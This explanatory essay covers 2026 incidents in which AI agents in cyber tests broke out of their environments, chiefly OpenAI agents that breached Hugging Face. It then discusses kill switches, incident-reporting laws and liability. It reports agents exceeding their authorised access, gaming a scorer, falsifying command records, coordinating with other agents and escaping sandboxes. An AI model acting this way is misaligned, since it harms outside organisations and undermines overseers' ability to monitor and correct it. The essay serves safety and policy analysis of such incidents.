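The best account of what the agents were doing is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

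OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these 1,200 agents later attacked Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

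Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without doing it. They did not submit these flags, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so submitting the flags would probably have earned full marks.

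The agents divided the work among themselves, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest of the group.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public. Early the next day, the same agent got one of the platform's servers to reveal private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board took part. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

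OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their task had no solution. The motive matters because keeping the answers off the internet might deter an agent that wants to copy them but would not deter one that wants to learn how to get a false answer past the scorer.

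They also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. This is stronger evidence than an earlier Fortune (2026) article, which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent can avoid needless damage and still know that it has no permission to be there.

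Some agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all of them small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. A false record could still mislead a monitor that relies on it.

The investigation has important limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents misled them. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover the missed warnings, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's response, so the public must rely on OpenAI's own account for much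 of what happened before and after the attack.

### Who noticed, and what ended it

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped the agents but could not identify it. The next day, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents.

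Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to the police. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to more unusual activity by agents in ExploitGym tests. In a separate break-in, this time into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, agents running on another internal model had used material that the earlier agents left behind to regain administrator access. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those passwords. The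 two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on the evening of July 19 and blocked new ones the next day. By July 25 it had shut down the research model and the models derived from it. OpenAI could therefore stop its agents once it understood what was happening, but the agents in this test had first reached the internet more than 11 days before the July 19 alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but staff had also received alerts in June and early July.

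### Breaches at other developers, and another at OpenAI

Anthropic found similar problems when it checked for them. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. Wijk and colleagues cite a report from Britain's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by such agents in its cyber tests.

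OpenAI had another breach two months after the first, even though it had paused part of its training for two weeks to improve security, as Fortune reported in August. A research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

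The breach took place on September 20, the date that The Geek, a Russian technology site, attributes to OpenAI. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV dates the breach to September 2, which does not fit OpenAI's account.

OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Australian government websites were among the places its models had reached. The notices show that the two breaches were not isolated, but OpenAI has not published how serious each case was, so it is unclear how many were as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

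### Training without the internet

OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no access to the live internet. It calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Agents still need to learn how to use websites, so the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents can communicate with one another only with authorisation.

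Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. After July, the company had cut most of the connections between its research systems and the internet, keeping a few for purposes such as logging and checking identities. The red team found flaws in almost every service that was still connected, and each flaw gave the agents some limited internet access. Agents also escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and found a way to communicate through a shared processor.

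Some of these flaws were in software that many other companies use. One was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and that the red team found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence about the monitors, but it does not rule out a route that takes more effort to exploit. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

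Cutting off internet access is closer to removing a hazard than to adding another filter. It also matches Apollo's advice to limit a system's tools and permissions, which developers can do without first settling how capable or trustworthy the system is. But it protects the public only during training. Customers will want agents that can use the live internet, so models will first get access to it later, when OpenAI relies more on alignment. OpenAI plans to restore broader access during training once its safeguards justify it, but has not said what safeguards would be sufficient.

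### Were these ordinary security errors?

Two writers at Breakthrough Journal, who usually argue against predictions of environmental catastrophe, think the incidents have mundane causes. During training, OpenAI rewarded cheating that it had failed to notice. It then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured sandbox and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and no evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

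Much of the record supports them. Many agents shared one password for the software library. Hugging Face users had left passwords in public. The September breach and Anthropic's breaches both involved configuration errors. A security team could have found and corrected any of these problems without a theory of how AI models behave.

OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that its normal safeguards would have helped a great deal. When it gave models the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tests fell to less than 1% of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, although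 seven agents might never have found one another.

The claim that every prominent incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits goes too far. The agent that first tried to get online through the software library was filling in a spreadsheet. Developers also run unreleased models every day without the full set of safeguards their products have, so evidence about products covers only part of the risk.

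### Or did the agents find paths nobody had foreseen?

The other explanation is that a system which pursues a goal persistently will find routes its developers did not think of. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and internet access, other people's passwords, allies and a falsified record all became useful for passing it. This explanation does not require the agents to be conscious or to want freedom.

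The agents exploited openings that OpenAI had left, but they also discovered several previously unknown flaws, including one in the rebuilt library within hours of the tests restarting. They also used a software distribution service to organise hundreds of agents. OpenAI had considered the risk of an agent contacting the outside world, but it had not planned for the possibility that agents on separate tasks would recruit one another.

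In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to get a post on a practice website to show a particular time, but the website had no setting for that. The agent took administrator control of its computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. Unauthorised sharing of information also rose sharply.

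OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it is hard to make sure every task can be solved as intended. The impossible task could count as an ordinary training error, since someone could have corrected it, but if some tasks will always have mistakes, a developer has to expect some agents to learn that breaking the rules works.

The two explanations are compatible. Ordinary errors account for most of the openings, and the agents' persistence accounts for how quickly they found them. A misconfigured service may go unnoticed for years if nobody is looking for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a single agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way past a boundary. If 1,200 agents try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

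1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

With 10,000 agents, it is more than 99.99%. If the agents can share what they find, one success is enough for all of them.

### More capable models

Repairs should make breaches rare if ordinary errors were the whole problem, but the evidence since July is discouraging. OpenAI had good reason to be careful after the Hugging Face breach, yet it had another breach in September. Its own red team then found flaws in nearly every connection it had kept. Complex computer systems always contain some errors, and people add new ones when they change them.

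A more capable model makes each remaining error more dangerous. In the example above, if each agent's chance of getting out rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, only 100 agents are needed for a 63% chance that at least one gets out. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, so a larger computing budget can raise the risk even if the model stays the same.

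Red-teaming with AI helps developers find errors before the agents in training do. But a red team can use only existing models, and the model in training may become better at attacking than any of them. A sandbox that has withstood today's best model therefore needs a safety margin for the next one, and nobody knows how to calculate that margin the way engineers do for the walls of a pressure tank.

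One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The second claim is harder to defend than the first, because the September breach was another warning, and OpenAI caught it before it caused known harm. The worry behind the second claim is that a later model might hide its plans better. In July, investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents described it openly in their reasoning and the records they tried to falsify were mostly intact.

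The record does not show what the agents would have done if a more harmful action had helped them pass the test, and the investigators did not examine this. Apollo warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability, resources and access that a single malfunction could lead to bounded or strict loss of control. Nothing about the Hugging Face attack shows that the agents had reached that point. But they did obtain more access than anyone had given them, which is one of the two ways Apollo expects such a state to arise. The other is people deliberately granting the access because it is useful.

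## What can be done once harm has begun?

Responding to an accident usually takes six steps: detecting the problem, stopping its source, containing the effects, notifying the people at risk, repairing the weakness and learning from what happened. The nuclear industry prepares for all six before a plant opens. Most of the work AI developers have published is on detecting problems and stopping them at the source.

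### Planning for failure

After Three Mile Island, where officials had to improvise evacuation advice, the NRC began to require an approved emergency plan for the area around each American plant. The plan assumes that the plant's protections have failed. Within about 10 miles, officials prepare to evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors. Within about 50 miles, they prepare to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people. The operator must alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Every two years, the plant and those authorities rehearse the plan together while federal evaluators watch for mistakes.

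A bad evacuation plan can keep a nuclear plant from opening. A utility finished the Shoreham plant on Long Island in the 1980s but never ran it commercially, largely because the county and state refused to take part in an evacuation they considered unworkable. Rehearsals also matter because emergency measures can themselves hurt people. Japanese officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath.

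Only parts of a plan exist for responding to harm from AI. *Deployment corrections* (2023) was an early attempt to work out what developers should do when their pre-release checks fall short. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held voluntary exercises in which companies and officials talked through an attack on an AI system. Neither covers what a hospital or a power company should do if an AI system causes a disaster.

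Responding is difficult partly because a language model has no equivalent of the 10-mile emergency planning zone around a US nuclear plant. But a developer can still decide in advance whom to call. If its monitoring shows that a user has obtained serious help with a pathogen, the developer needs a contact at a public health agency who will understand the message and know what to do next.

### Detecting and stopping

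Before the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored mainly the internal use of its best models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this left out some training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of any use of Astra with tools.

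The breach of September 20 showed that detecting a problem is not enough to stop it. OpenAI's monitor detected that a model in training had got around its internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run continued until staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which confused staff about whether it should have stopped. OpenAI's August target for deciding whether to pause after its most serious alerts was 30 minutes.

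On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, the system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes how it works:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room.
2. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model sends Control Room the number and asks for permission.
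3. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the model produces nothing more for it.

The shutdown does not depend on the job's own code, which is an improvement on asking each research team to build its own switch. The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores permissions temporarily so that the software doesn't have to wait for a new answer every time. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

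If Control Room itself fails or an attacker disables it, the software refuses every request. Many reactors follow the same principle. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction.

OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research workload in which a model produces output. However, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that at launch the automatic refusal applied only to research on frontier models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, because the system can only refuse models that request permission. Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the company's other public services. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), OpenAI says those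 services already have their own shutdown tools.

No outsider has published a test of the 35-second figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent results, how often it has used Control Room, or how many of those stops were false alarms. One of METR's two planned assessments at OpenAI will examine monitoring, according to ITPro, so it may provide some outside evidence about the alerts that trigger a stop.

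The figure also excludes the time staff take to decide. In September, Control Room would have removed the mechanical problem, but staff could still have spent two hours deciding. In July, stopping the agents soon after they first broke into Hugging Face would have prevented most of the attack, whether the stop took 35 seconds or five minutes. The developer gains more by deciding sooner than by reducing the 35 seconds to zero.

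A longer pause is less disruptive than developers sometimes suggest. When OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. But researchers used much of the spare capacity for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A developer therefore seems able to halt one dangerous model without leaving its computers idle, though such a pause may do little to slow the company's research as a whole.

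### What stopping the model cannot undo

Stopping a model prevents it from producing anything more. It does not affect what has already left the model:

- **A pathogen** spreads from person to person without any further help from AI. Doctors, vaccines and isolation can limit the outbreak, but the developer cannot.
- **Stolen data** can exist in any number of copies. The victim can replace a stolen password, which makes the old one useless, but nobody can replace a medical history.
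- **Copied software** keeps running on the machines that installed it. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, deleting the package from the public library would not have cleaned any of the 15.

Control Room has the same limit on a smaller scale. CIOL points out that a research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If an agent has already started a program, someone has to find and stop it separately.

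A developer can recall a closed model because every user reaches it through the developer's computers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them too much. The company could also have taken smaller steps, such as blocking some users or disabling a tool.

Nobody can recall published weights in this way. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies remained on people's own computers. If 10,000 people download a dangerous model and 99% agree to delete it, 100 people still have it, probably including those who most wanted to misuse it. For open-weight models, the response therefore has to focus on protecting possible targets, for example by fixing software that the model can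 attack.

### The Medicare case

The July breach prompted developers to disclose other incidents. In one of them, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme:

- **June 18, 2026:** The agent gained access.
- **August:** OpenAI discovered the access, between six and eleven weeks after it happened.
- **September 10:** OpenAI told the Australian government, 84 days after the access.
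- **October:** OpenAI acknowledged the case before a parliamentary hearing.

OpenAI therefore knew about the access 10 to 40 days before it told the government. Better monitoring could shorten the delay in detecting access, but the delay in reporting it came from people deciding what to say and when. Until a government knows about an intrusion, it can't change its passwords in response, look for anything the intruder left behind or save records that it would normally delete.

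Data breach laws usually make the organisation that held the data responsible for reporting the breach. But that organisation can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and the developer of the AI agent that broke in may be the only one that knows. A separate reporting duty for AI developers would help in such cases.

### Which incidents must developers report?

Such duties now exist in California and the EU, and will take effect in New York on January 1, 2027. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest models. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has it. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines to the Act's general duty.

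| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
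| RAISE Act | Nearly the same events | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The same events and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

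SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

American thresholds are so high that an intrusion like the Medicare case might not have to be reported. If nobody is hurt, SB 53 requires a developer to report an intrusion only if the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes. An agent that gets into an unsecured part of a government website may not have deceived anyone. The EU Code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, although a developer could dispute whether a particular breach was serious.

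The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. Even if SB 53 had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI could have told the authorities on September 10 and met the 15-day limit if it had discovered the access on or after August 26. A developer that monitors its models poorly can comply with every deadline because it never discovers the incidents.

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, a sensible choice because that office already coordinates responses to earthquakes and fires. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. This secrecy may encourage developers to be frank, but it also delays any warning to others with the same weakness. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

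### Learning from near misses

American nuclear operators must report many events that hurt nobody, such as a safety system that would not have worked if the plant had needed it. They report the most urgent events within an hour and send a detailed account of many others within 60 days. The NRC publishes these accounts, so an engineer at one plant can read about a faulty valve at another before the same type of valve fails at her own.

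Aviation makes it safer for people to admit mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, controllers and mechanics to report their own errors. NASA is a good choice to receive these reports because it does not enforce aviation rules, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

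After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of both the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules. This independence lets the board conclude that the FAA's own rules contributed to the crash. The board can demand records and interview staff, but it can only recommend changes.

Even this system can react too slowly, and reports and investigators help only if someone acts on what they find. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, pilots received new instructions, but the model stayed in service. Regulators grounded it worldwide only after another crashed in March 2019.

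AI has no comparable investigator. OpenAI invited the outside researchers who examined the July breach, and they did not examine the warnings that its staff missed. Its new embedded evaluators also work under restrictions. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may still stay silent, a problem that NASA's confidential system solves for pilots.

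Public databases record only some AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and a similar monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, rely largely on news reports. They can record a breach after a company admits it, but they leave out most of the near misses that companies don't disclose.

Those near misses could reveal causes that several companies share. ITPro reports that misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from the same testing firm, Irregular. If the first company affected had reported its incident to a common database, the others might have checked their own arrangements with Irregular.

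### A national incident regime

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a more demanding system for the United States. Alejandro Ortega works at Apollo Research, and his proposal has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", which is a safety case limited to extreme threats. Any event that weakens a claim in it counts as an incident.
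2. **Rapid response.** The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency can coordinate an emergency containment.
3. **Stronger defences.** The agency investigates with extensive access to the system and can require all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

The best part of Ortega's rule is its definition of an incident. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit flaws in real software. If a researcher shows that it can, the developer has to report this within 24 hours, even if nobody has attacked anything. Under SB 53, the developer would normally not have to report it until much later, and perhaps not until someone was hurt. Ortega's rule would also keep safety cases up to date, since the developer would have to reconsider a claim after each incident.

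But the definition depends on the quality of the case. A developer could make vague or modest claims so that few events weaken them. The case could also omit a danger nobody has thought of, so the first sign of that danger might not count as an incident. An agency could reduce the first problem by reviewing cases before release, but the second would remain.

Ortega supports each part of the proposal by pointing to similar rules in nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. He argues that these industries are good models because accidents in each, like the worst AI accidents, could kill thousands of people within months. But equally severe accidents can develop in very different ways. The NRC knows where every reactor is and can send an inspector, but an agency trying to contain an open-weight model has no equivalent site to inspect.

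His proposal also gives the same agency the power to investigate incidents and to order changes, two jobs that American aviation deliberately separates. An agency that had ordered an inadequate safeguard would later have to investigate its own decision. A separate investigator would fix this, though the process would be somewhat slower.

The proposal's largest gap is that it covers only publicly released systems. Most of the agents in the July breach ran on an internal research model, and the September breach happened during training. Ortega notes that developers could, in principle, write the same kind of case for internal use, which looks essential after the events of 2026.

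### Who pays?

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American courts do not always accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI risk framework, could also influence what courts expect of AI developers.

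This is plausible, but negligence is hard to prove in AI cases. A victim would have to learn how the developer tested its model, find an expert who can say what a careful developer would have done, and show that the model made a difference. The last point would be especially hard to show if an attacker had combined AI advice with textbooks.

Most countries with nuclear power make the plant's operator strictly liable, which means victims have to show that the accident caused their losses but not that anyone was careless. The law also usually makes the operator alone responsible, so victims do not have to work out whether to sue its suppliers. Kierans and colleagues add that operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties, and they want AI companies to remain responsible for misuse of their models in much the same way.

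The comparison is strongest for agents that a developer runs itself. When OpenAI's agents break into someone's computers, OpenAI chose the model, the task and the sandbox, so making it pay without proof of carelessness seems fair. The comparison is weaker for a model that a stranger downloaded, altered and used in a crime. Strict liability in such cases might stop companies from publishing weights at all, which some people would consider a benefit and others a serious loss.

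Liability also cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. Even if courts worked perfectly, it would have a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies on safety.

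Compulsory insurance ensures that some money is available. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Compensation for Fukushima has exceeded ¥10 trillion, which is several times as much. Japanese law set no cap on the plant owner's liability, but the owner still needed government money to pay the compensation.

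Kierans and colleagues see a cap as a way to persuade AI developers to accept certification and document their safety work. A cap could also make insurance possible, because insurers will not promise to cover unlimited losses. But it leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for losses above the cap, and it weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. In the example above, a $16 billion cap would cut the developer's expected loss from $1 billion to $160 million a year.

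European law is moving towards strict liability for some harms. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised product liability law treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product without proving negligence. They still have to show that an AI model was defective, which is difficult when nobody has specified its correct behaviour.

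### Responses used so far

Most responses to the 2026 incidents have come from developers and their victims. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' code, paused training twice and warned other organisations. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems. California's lawsuit is a serious attempt to hold a developer responsible, but a court has yet to decide it. ITPro says the lawsuit cites 80 incidents as evidence of "loss of control".

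OpenAI has installed Control Room, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has stopped a dangerous run. The reporting laws in California and the EU are in force, but there is little public record of their use. A national incident regime, a government power to coordinate emergency containment, and a compensation fund for AI disasters exist only as proposals.

Emergency services have dealt with epidemics, power cuts and cyberattacks many times, and they would have to deal with the consequences of an AI disaster too, but they lack practice in working with AI developers. SB 53 can require a developer to contact the authorities within 24 hours, but it does not require developers and authorities to practise this together.
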